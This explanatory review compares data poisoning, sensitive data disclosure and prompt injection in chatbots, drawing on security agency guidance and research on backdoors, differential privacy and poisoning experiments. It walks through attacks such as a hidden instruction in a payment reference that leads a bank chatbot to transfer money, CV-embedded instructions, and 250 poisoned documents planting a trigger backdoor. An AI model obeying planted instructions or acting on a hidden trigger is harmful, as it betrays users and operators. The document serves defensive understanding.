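# Data poisoning, sensitive data disclosure and prompt injection in AI chatbots: a comparison of the evidence

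## How a chatbot works and where the three weaknesses lie

An AI chatbot is software that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. It also includes the operator's instructions, a store of documents, a memory of earlier conversations, connections to other software and the chat window. Companies use chatbots to serve customers, search internal files and write code, so the chatbots often handle private information and sometimes act on a user's behalf.

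Discussions of chatbot security often focus on three weaknesses. Data poisoning is tampering with the text that a model learns from. Sensitive data disclosure occurs when a chatbot reveals private, secret or proprietary information to someone who has no right to it. Prompt injection occurs when text that reaches the model while it prepares an answer makes it act against the wishes of its operator or user. This grouping comes from security guidance. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) lists hidden manipulative inputs, poisoning and the extraction of confidential information, while France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, sorts attacks into manipulation, infection and exfiltration in *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024). The grouping is a convention, however, and Martin R (2023) singled out only injection and poisoning in *Thinking about the security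 of AI systems*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

### From training text to an answer

Suppose a customer asks their bank's chatbot whether they are spending more this month than last. Most of the work behind the answer was done long before, in training. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, a developer runs the model over text, much of it from the public web, and compares the model's prediction at each point with the actual next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right token slightly more likely. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about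 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget.

At that scale, developers gather text from many sources, and usually no single organisation controls all of it. Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the pages, so whoever controls an address on the day of the download can choose what the model learns from it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of those addresses. The altered pages can be very difficult to find in a large collection.

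A pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning, a set of smaller training stages, corrects this. For InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, people first wrote ideal answers and the model learned to imitate them. People then compared different answers, and a second model learned to predict which ones they preferred. Finally, training adjusted the first model to favour answers that the second scored highly. The bank or its supplier may fine-tune the model further on its own material.

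Data poisoning can occur at any of these stages, since each depends on text or ratings that outsiders may supply. Training is also one source of disclosure, because a model's weights can retain some passages of the training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. A later query can then cause the model to reproduce those passages.

The weights normally don't change when the customer's question arrives. Software around the model assembles one long text, the context window, which is everything the model reads before it answers. The window usually opens with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions on matters such as tone, permitted topics and available tools. The conversation so far follows, perhaps with notes from memory about earlier sessions. Many chatbots also use retrieval: they fetch documents or web pages at answer time. In the typical design that ANSSI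 describes, a database stores each document as numbers so that software can find the passages closest to the question and add them to the window. For the spending question, the chatbot would also need a list of the customer's recent transactions.

Prompt injection enters with the text that fills this window. The bank wrote the system prompt, the customer wrote the question, and strangers may have written some of the retrieved pages or the reference lines on incoming payments. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, traces the problem to this mixing, because nothing enforces a separation between instructions and data, and the model resolves conflicts between them using patterns it learned in training.

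Developers mark each part of the context window with tags that show its role, such as system, user or tool, and train models to give some roles more weight than others. According to vendors' documents summarised in *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, the provider's own system prompt has full authority, and the operator's prompt and most tool descriptions have high authority. But the tags are themselves text in the same sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers wrapped the same ordinary web passages in each of five role tags. To isolate the effect of the tags, they built probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. When a passage's style suggested one role and its tag another, the model's internal activity mainly reflected the style. A web passage that sounds like a user can therefore gain some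 of a user's authority.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time. If it produces a request in an agreed format, the surrounding software can run a tool to look up a balance, send an email or make a transfer. The result goes back into the context window, and the model continues from there. A system that repeats this loop until it has finished a task is called an agent. Each tool result is another opportunity for prompt injection, and each output can disclose information to the user or, through a tool, to someone else.

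A chatbot's tools also determine how much damage an attack can do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC post, David C (2025) advises designers to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call. A chatbot that can only display text can still mislead its user, and a tool that moves money adds the risk of financial loss.

### What counts as poisoning

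Data poisoning requires the attacker to control part of the training data. The attacker might degrade a model's answers in general, or might change only its answers to certain questions, which NIST calls targeted poisoning. A still narrower attack plants a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

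Data poisoning differs from two related attacks. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model itself or offers a doctored model for others to download, and does not need to tamper with someone else's training set. In "RAG poisoning" (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), the attacker plants malicious material in the sources that a chatbot consults. The UK government's *AI insights prompt risks* lists this as an attack distinct from data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as indirect prompt injection, which fits the mechanism, because a planted document changes what the model reads but not its weights, and the effect ends when someone removes the document. Poisoned training data is harder to remedy, because deleting it after training does not change the weights.

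### What counts as injection

David C notes that the software-security group OWASP ranks prompt injection first among risks to LLM applications. Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. They compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. David C considers the comparison dangerous. A database engine treats commands and data differently, and programmers can use that difference to keep a visitor's text from ever running as a command. An LLM makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. David C prefers to compare prompt injection to an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

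Injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types the text into the chat. It is indirect when the text arrives in outside content, such as an email, a web page or a file. In one of David C's examples, a job applicant who never uses the recruiter's screening system hides a line of text in a CV, and the system follows it as if the recruiter had written it. In direct injection the user attacks the operator, while many indirect attacks harm a user who has only asked for something like a summary of a page.

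Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, the attempt to get a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse, though many people confuse the two. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* distinguish them by the attacker's aim, which is to obtain forbidden content in a jailbreak and to take over the application's task in an injection. *SoK* instead defines a jailbreak by its goal and by its target, which is the model's safety training, and defines injection by its method, since the attack has to override an instruction that the model should have trusted.

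On that second test, prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, but neither contains the other. A customer who gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has injected a prompt but not jailbroken the bot, since the attack breaks only the shop's own rules. Someone who gets forbidden content from a model with no system prompt has jailbroken it without overriding anyone's instructions. NIST's usage is less consistent. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak in their glossary as an attack by the user, but later include jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection, where the attacker is a third party.

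The test by method is more useful for comparing evidence because experiments on the two problems measure different things. A set of toxic requests shows how reliably a model refuses, but a model could refuse every one of them and still follow an instruction hidden in a web page. *SoK* therefore leaves out benchmarks that consist only of harmful requests, though it keeps techniques that began as jailbreaks and were later used in injections.

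### Three places from which data leaks

A chatbot can disclose information from its training data, its context window or stored conversations, and what a leak proves depends on which of these it came from.

Leaked training data comes from the model's weights. An attacker who knows the opening words of a passage can sometimes get a model to complete it, including an email address or phone number. Vassilev and colleagues note that, generally, the more an attacker already knows, the more they can extract. To measure such leaks, researchers insert unique invented secrets, called canaries, into the training text and later check whether the model reproduces them. The weights carry no access rights, so if a model has memorised a customer's address, the operator cannot restrict that memory to certain users and can only try to stop the model from repeating it.

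When a chatbot leaks information from its context window, the model is repeating text it was given as it answered, so no memorisation is involved. The system prompt can leak this way, and so can the contents of a database or a PDF that the operator meant the chatbot only to summarise. According to Vassilev and colleagues, simply asking for the information is sometimes enough. Access rights can help. ANSSI advises that a chatbot's answers should respect the restrictions on each user. If retrieval never fetches a document for a given user, that document cannot leak to them from the context window.

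Stored conversations are the third place. Operators keep chat logs, and some products also store memories for use in later sessions. A fault in ordinary software, such as a badly configured database, can expose these records even if the model works as intended. Data can also move between the three places over time. The BSI warns that providers may use what people type for further training. If the model memorises a private conversation during that training, the conversation can leak from the weights of a later version.

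### Which security properties each attack breaks

Security specialists describe damage in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. For a chatbot, ANSSI counts training data, users' queries, model weights and internal documents among those secrets. Integrity means that behaviour and data stay correct, including the weights and the scripts and settings around them. Availability means that the service stays usable. ANSSI adds a fourth requirement, traceability, so that when something goes wrong, investigators can reconstruct what the system did.

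NIST's index of attacks on generative AI uses the same three properties, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. The table rearranges the index to give each attack one row.

| Attack in NIST's index (March 2025) | Availability | Integrity | Confidentiality ("privacy") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (direct) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data poisoning | Yes | Yes | – |
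| Backdoor poisoning | – | Yes | Yes |
| Targeted poisoning | – | Yes | – |
| Misaligned outputs | – | Yes | – |
| Data extraction | – | – | Yes |
| Prompt extraction | – | – | Yes |
| Training data attacks | – | – | Yes |
| Membership inference (learning whether a record was in the training data) | – | – | Yes |
| Leaking information from user interactions | – | – | Yes |
| Compromising connected resources | – | – | Yes |

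The index also has two headings outside the three properties: misuse, whose only entry is prompt injection, and supply-chain attacks, whose only entry is model poisoning. NIST planned to revise the report every year, but its website still lists the March 2025 edition as final. In June 2025 NIST added a notice to the web page for Vassilev and colleagues about an error on the first page of the index. That page contains the availability entries for generative AI, so they deserve a little more caution than the entries for the other two properties.

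Both forms of injection can affect availability, integrity and confidentiality, because a model that follows an attacker's text can misuse any part of the system it controls. The effect on availability is the least obvious. Vassilev and colleagues describe planted text that gives the model a time-consuming task before it answers, tells it not to use its search tool, or garbles its output so that the software that receives it fails. Planted text may also compromise integrity by causing the model to write a false summary or hide a source from the user, and confidentiality by causing an assistant to forward private emails.

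An effect marked with a dash in the table may still be possible. The table lists a confidentiality effect for backdoor poisoning but not for data poisoning, even though poisoning the training data is a standard way to plant a backdoor. An attacker can breach confidentiality by poisoning the data so that a trigger makes the model release secrets. The categories overlap, so anyone who reads the table as a complete list of causes and effects will underrate data poisoning.

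The rows also mix routes of attack with an outcome. Poisoning and injection are ways for an attacker to get in, whatever happens next. Disclosure is a possible result, and so are "data extraction" and "prompt extraction", which the attacker may have achieved through a direct question, a planted web page or a backdoor. An email that makes an assistant send private files to a stranger is therefore both injection and disclosure, and anyone who adds up incidents under the three headings will count it twice.

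Disclosure also happens without an attacker, as when an employee pastes a contract into an unapproved public chatbot. ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which agencies from 18 other countries co-signed, warns that "shadow AI", the use of public chatbots without the IT department's approval, can lead to the loss of confidential data. The NIST index doesn't include such leaks because Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that arise outside adversarial use. Any comparison that relies on catalogues of attacks will therefore tend to understate disclosure relative to the other two weaknesses.

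### One bank, three failures

The invented bank from earlier can suffer each of the three failures. Its chatbot answers questions about accounts, retrieves documents from an internal store and can make transfers. Every few months the bank fine-tunes the model on past conversations that customers rated helpful.

The first failure is poisoning. Fraudsters get slanted conversations into the set of rated examples, and the next version of the model recommends their sham investment fund to customers who mention retirement savings. It answers other questions normally. The bank's system prompt and documents are in order, and the customers who lose money typed nothing unusual. This is a failure of integrity, and it comes from a training run that finished weeks before the first bad answer.

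The second is an accidental disclosure. An employee copies a folder of complaint letters into the document store and forgets to restrict it to staff. A customer asks how long complaints usually take. Retrieval finds a closely matching passage in someone else's letter, and the answer includes that person's name and the size of their overdraft. Confidentiality has failed even though the model memorised nothing and the customer asked a reasonable question.

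The injection example follows a hypothetical scenario from *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* (David C, 2023). A criminal sends a customer a transaction request with an instruction to the chatbot hidden in the reference line. Some days later, the customer asks the chatbot whether they are spending more this month than last. The software loads the recent transactions into the context window, the model treats the hidden text as an instruction, and the chatbot transfers the customer's money to the criminal. This is indirect injection, and it breaks integrity. If the hidden instruction had been to send the criminal a copy of the customer's bank statement, the same method would have led to a disclosure.

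## What theory says can and cannot be prevented

The invented bank can stop the leak of complaint letters by restricting access to one folder. It is harder to say whether the bank can ever rule out a hidden instruction in a payment reference, or a flaw that someone planted during training. Testing alone cannot settle this, because a chatbot that has resisted every attack so far may fail against the next one. Theorists instead describe a system mathematically and work out what must follow. Their conclusions apply to a real chatbot only if the assumptions in that description hold for it.

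### Instructions and data in one channel

SQL injection attacks date from the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and are now rare. Parameterised queries are a complete remedy for them. The website's program gives the database a fixed command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as the value for the blank, instead of pasting the text into the command. If the form asks for a surname, the database only compares the text with stored surnames, even if the text is a working command.

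In December 2025 David C argued that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection misleads designers, because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed as completely. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by separating commands from values, but language models have no such separation. Developers can mark a web page as data, train the model to give such text less weight, or screen it for suspicious phrases, but he sees these measures as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. Screening for known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C advises designers to limit the harm a successful injection could do, and to avoid language models where they can't accept the remaining risk.

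David C argues from how models process text that prompt injection "may never" be fully preventable. This argument from design explains why injection is possible and why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over, but it isn't a proof. It doesn't rule out a model that learns to tell instructions from data with almost no mistakes, or a new kind of model with that boundary built in.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to turn the argument into a theorem. They require that a model's decisions to refuse a request, use a tool or write to memory depend only on what untrusted text means, and never on how the writer encoded it. Their proof begins with the problem of telling trusted text from untrusted text by the model's internal activity. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate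 is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the two kinds of text produce identical patterns of activity) to 1 (the patterns never overlap). With a TV of 0.9, even the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time. The proof then notes that untrusted text must feed into the model's decisions, because a model that ignored it could not answer questions about it. Lastly, training covers a finite number of wordings and an attacker can choose from endlessly many, so good behaviour in training guarantees nothing about the rest.

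That last step shows that training cannot certify a model as safe, which is a weaker conclusion than "impossible" suggests. It does not show that every model can be defeated by some wording. For example, a model that refused every request would meet the requirement, although it would be useless.

The overlap in internal activity is also partly an assumption. Pant and colleagues compared system prompts with user messages inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and found that the two differed most in the early-middle layers and less by the final ones. This fits the conclusion of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that role boundaries are clear in the interface but disappear inside the model. But Pant and colleagues' statistic can be low for two groups that are close together without overlapping, so it can't confirm the assumption. The theorem also doesn't apply to systems that process trusted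 and untrusted text separately, or that let software outside the model control tool permissions.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower defence, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. An ideal wrapper would give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every rewritten prompt score below some danger threshold. They proved that no wrapper can do all three if the space of prompts is connected, which roughly means that it has no gap between safe and unsafe prompts. The wrapper must leave safe prompts unchanged right up to the threshold. Because it gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must also leave unchanged some prompt exactly at the threshold, which therefore doesn't score below it. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

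A prompt at the threshold is only barely unsafe. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises steeply beyond the threshold. Real prompts are strings of separate characters, with no smooth path from one to the next. For a finite set of prompts, they prove only that a wrapper that makes everything safe must give at least two different prompts the same rewrite. An operator may accept this if one of the two was an attack. The theorem doesn't cover blocklists, filters on the model's output, better training or human review.

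*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filtering either prompts or responses for harmful content can be computationally intractable. Because the result concerns harmful content, it applies more directly to jailbreaks than to prompt injection.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) questions whether separating instructions from data is the right goal. In one example, an email asks an assistant to arrange a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no disguised command, and the right response depends on whether the approval is real. An assistant that disregards all such statements will fail when the approval is genuine, and one that accepts them can be fooled. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that no fixed rule can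 block every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests.

They call the argument informal, and it depends on the assistant being unable to check whether the approval is real. An assistant that could look up the approval in the company's records would avoid the dilemma, at least in this case. Still, the example shows that even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop an attacker who lies.

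### Why a model may need to memorise

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that the most accurate models sometimes have to memorise individual examples as well as learn general patterns. By his definition, a model has memorised an example's label if it gives the right label after training on that example, but would probably not have done so without it.

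Suppose a collection of animal photographs includes a single okapi. A model trained on the collection probably won't recognise another okapi unless it learns from that one picture. One okapi hardly matters, but many kinds of data have a "long tail", a large number of rare cases that together make up a good share of the whole, and a model that ignores them all loses accuracy. A useful rare example and a mislabelled one look statistically alike during training, as *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023), a survey of the subject, explains, so the model has to memorise both.

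Feldman proved this for classification, where the model picks a label. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments on images and language support the theory, but it is unclear how far it extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

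Feldman's theorem is about memorising labels, such as that a picture shows an okapi. It does not show that a chatbot must recite a customer's letter word for word, which is the kind of leak that worries a bank. It does suggest why developers can't simply train a model to keep useful rare examples and drop private ones, because nothing in the training objective separates the two.

### What differential privacy guarantees

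Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, give the standard definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set of outcomes S. The symbols have these meanings:

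- D and D′ might be the bank's data with and without one customer's letter.
- M involves random choices, so M(D), the model it produces from D, can differ from run to run.
- S is any collection of possible models, such as all those that would reveal the customer's account number.
- Pr is the probability over the random choices in training.
- ε (epsilon) sets the largest factor by which one record can change a probability. Smaller values give more privacy.
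- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance on top of that factor.

With ε = 2 the factor is e², or about 7.4. If a model trained without the letter had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the account number, adding the letter could raise the chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. The same limit applies to useful facts. If a model trained without the okapi picture had a 1% chance of naming the animal, adding the picture could raise that to only about 7.4%. Feldman defines memorisation as the difference that one example makes, and differential privacy caps that difference, so it is likely to reduce accuracy on rare facts.

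The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of changed records grows. Changing k records one at a time applies the bound k times, so the factor becomes e^(kε) and the δ term grows too. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) uses this rule, known as group privacy, to analyse attackers who add several poisoned examples.

In one laboratory experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If each document counts as one record and ε = 2, the factor is e^500, a number with 218 digits. Since no probability can exceed 1, a bound that large puts no useful limit on what the poisoner can achieve. For an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance, seven records are already enough to push the bound past 1. A developer would need an ε of 0.008 to keep the factor for 250 records at 7.4, the factor for a single record when ε = 2.

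Ma and colleagues worked out what this means for a poisoner. They score each possible model by how far it is from what the attacker wants. When δ is zero, an attacker who changes k records can't bring the expected score below e^(−kε) times its original value. To cut the expected score to a tenth, the attacker must therefore change at least two records if ε is 2, and at least 24 if ε is 0.1.

These figures are minimums, and a real attacker may need more. In experiments on simple learning methods, Ma and colleagues found that their attacks were less effective than the bound allowed. A differentially private model might therefore resist 250 poisoned documents, but its privacy guarantee does not ensure that it will.

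### VaultGemma and the cost in quality

Google researchers have pretrained a language model entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the open model, which has one billion weights and was trained on the same mix of data as Google's earlier Gemma 2 models. At each training step, the software limited each example's influence and added random noise. The resulting guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

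This guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, rather than each person or document. A sequence may contain several short documents or part of a long one. Repeated sequences count separately, so the guarantee is weaker for a phone number that appears on many web pages than for one that appears once.

To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of the training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or near matches. The Gemma models trained without differential privacy all showed some memorisation.

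Private training lowers a model's scores on ordinary tests of ability. The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in percent, with those of Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, and GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
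| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and colleagues say VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. It falls furthest behind Gemma 3 on trivia questions, as expected if rare facts require memorisation. But Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe, so private training may not explain the whole gap.

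VaultGemma also writes less accurately than Gemma 3 1B. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of each model's writing was factually correct. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. On AI topics, it scored 43.2%, against 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 27.7% for GPT-2.

### How damage grows with the share of poison

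Differential privacy bounds the worst that a poisoner could do. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, asked how much a model's general quality declines as the poisoned share of its training data grows. They measured quality by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, and compared each poisoned model with a clean one trained in the same way. The damage is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. In their experiments it roughly followed a power law,

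damage ≈ C × p^a

where p is the poisoned share of the tokens, C is a constant and the exponent a is not a whole number.

The fractional exponent is surprising. Training brings a model's error close to a minimum. If a little poison shifts the model by a distance proportional to p, and the error curves smoothly around that minimum, the error rises in proportion to p². Halder and colleagues proved that any sufficiently smooth training problem gives an exponent of 2, apart from special cases. A fractional exponent therefore requires some departure from smoothness.

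They found one in a model simple enough to solve exactly, a form of linear regression in which most clean examples are small and a few are very large. A number q sets how rare the large ones are. The learner caps the influence of each example. A high cap preserves more information from the rare, large examples but also gives poisoned examples more influence. When the learner uses the best cap for each level of poison, the exponent depends on how much data it has per feature.

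| Setting | Damage grows as | Exponent if q = 2 | Effect of cutting the poisoned share 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth problem | p² | 2 | Damage falls 10,000-fold |
| Ample data for each feature | p^(2 − 2/q) | 1 | Damage falls 100-fold |
| Little data for each feature | p^(q/(q + 2)) | 0.5 | Damage falls 10-fold |

With ample data, clean examples dilute the poison on every feature. With little data, most features receive no poison, but a single poisoned example can overwhelm the few clean ones on the feature it hits. Removing most of the poison helps much less with little data than with ample data. This ordering holds when q is above about 1.24 and reverses below that.

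In computer simulations of the regression model, the exponents matched the predictions. The theory fits language models less closely. Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion weights and mixed either gibberish or unexpected passages of French into the training data. The power law held approximately, but its exponent and constant drifted during training and differed between model sizes, so the figures from one model do not carry over to another.

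To connect the two, Halder and colleagues suggest that stopping training after a limited time acts like the cap in the regression model. This requires the curvature of the valley to follow a particular pattern, and they found evidence of that pattern in one model with 168 million weights. It also requires training to stop at about the point where the formula applies, which they assume. So far, the theory explains how a fractional exponent could arise, but it can't forecast the damage to a new chatbot.

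Halder and colleagues cite evidence that an attacker may need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents to create a working backdoor, however large the training set. In a very large set, those documents would be a tiny share of the text and would barely affect overall quality. A developer who watched only for a general decline in quality would probably miss the attack.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

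Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that inspecting the finished model for a backdoor instead can be hopeless if the attacker trained the model. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to build a program for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate program but keeps a secret key, which lets it make tiny changes to any application, such as adjusting the last digits of the amount requested, so that the program approves it.

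One of their methods works on any model and uses digital signatures, which let software confirm that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The altered model checks its input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. Nobody without the key can forge a signature, so an inspector who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly find even one input that triggers the change.

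Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the process. Finding the backdoor would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer.

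The signature method requires the attacker to alter the model, and the other constructions require control over the training process. Someone who only slips documents into a web crawl can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not be undetectable in this strong sense. In October 2026, Kaneko proved a related limit in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. It applies to attackers who act only through the labels of poisoned examples, meaning the responses paired with them. If training can teach a model to recognise the trigger from a certain number of examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover the rule for recognising it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the model can't learn it from the poisoned examples, so the attacker can't plant it this way.

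Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret. When the secret was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together. When recovering the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The proof assumes that the defender has the model's weights and already holds examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. In practice, such examples come from deliberate testing or from an investigation after an attack. Kaneko's result therefore concerns working out a backdoor's rule and does not guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor.

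### What remains open for real chatbots

None of the injection theorems gives a failure rate, so how often current chatbots fail has to be measured by experiment. A chatbot that obeys one hidden instruction in ten and a chatbot that obeys one in ten million both lack a guarantee, but they pose very different risks to a bank. Pant and colleagues tried five known attack techniques on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Both models refused the harmful request every time, and only the length and wording of their answers changed. Five techniques are too few to show that a model is safe, but the result does show that a model without a guarantee can still resist attacks. A bank can also have separate software ask the customer to confirm each transfer, and the theorem by Pant and colleagues doesn't apply to decisions made outside the model.

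Differential privacy protects only the data used in the private training, not a complaint letter that retrieval places in the context window or a database of stored chats. If the bank fine-tuned VaultGemma on customer conversations without differential privacy, those conversations would not be protected either. VaultGemma is also small, and Sinha and colleagues leave open how far better methods and larger private models can close the gap in quality.

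The proofs about hidden backdoors mean that a bank depends on its supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues proved their strongest result for models far simpler than a chatbot, but Kaneko notes that later researchers hid backdoors by writing them directly into a model's weights. A bank that downloads a finished model therefore can't count on inspection to reveal a backdoor planted by a dishonest trainer. If the trainer is honest and only the data was poisoned, it may be feasible to recover the trigger rule, but only after someone comes across the trigger.

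## Laboratory experiments on poisoned training data

Until late 2025, researchers usually expressed the amount of text an attacker would have to add to a training set to change the finished model as a percentage of the training data. This was reassuring because developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would have to add more poisoned text to reach the same percentage. At 0.1%, an attacker would have to plant a billion tokens in a training set of a trillion.

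### The percentage assumption

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could alter parts of widely used datasets without breaking into anything. One way was to buy lapsed web addresses that a dataset listed. Another was to edit Wikipedia just before one of the periodic snapshots that developers train on, since the snapshot can preserve a malicious edit even if volunteers soon undo it. The researchers conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way.

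*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) used that estimate to judge whether an attacker could control 0.1% of a whole training set. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an open model, so an attacker could have poisoned a little under 0.3% of OLMo's data through Wikipedia alone.

They then tested the 0.1% dose by training models of about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 100 million were poison. Next, they fine-tuned each model on clean data, first on good answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. They tested four attacks, each on separate models. Three used a trigger to make the model write gibberish, repeat the private contents of its context window, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model in every conversation, for example towards one brand of printer.

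Three of the four attacks still worked after fine-tuning. In one, the trigger made some models respond to every prompt with gibberish, and this attack remained effective when Zhang and colleagues cut the poisoned share of the training data to 0.001%. The attack on safety training failed because the trigger changed what the models wrote, often into nonsense, but did not make them measurably less safe than clean models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which were trained on only about 5% of OLMo's full training data, may have been too weak to learn such a complex response.

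All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so 0.1% was always the same number of tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

### The same 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of poisoned documents while increasing the amount of clean text, so the poisoned share of the training data fell. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common estimate of the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model and training set, with between 6 and 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and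 repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

Souly and colleagues poisoned the training data so that models would produce gibberish in response to a trigger. This is a failure of availability, since anyone whose prompt contains the trigger gets no usable answer. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to hold a conversation. They gave each model 300 opening passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next, which is higher for gibberish. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded.

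With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens (250 × 1,680). The table shows how small a share of each standard training set that is.

| Model weights | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
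| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share falls about 22-fold from the first row to the last, yet the attack worked about equally well. The backdoor also appeared at similar points in training, after the models had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. If so, larger training sets help attackers, who have more places to plant text but do not need to plant more of it.

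The figure of 250 is only a rough threshold. Souly and colleagues did not test any number between 100 and 250, so the minimum for this behaviour could lie anywhere in that range. Other behaviours may need more.

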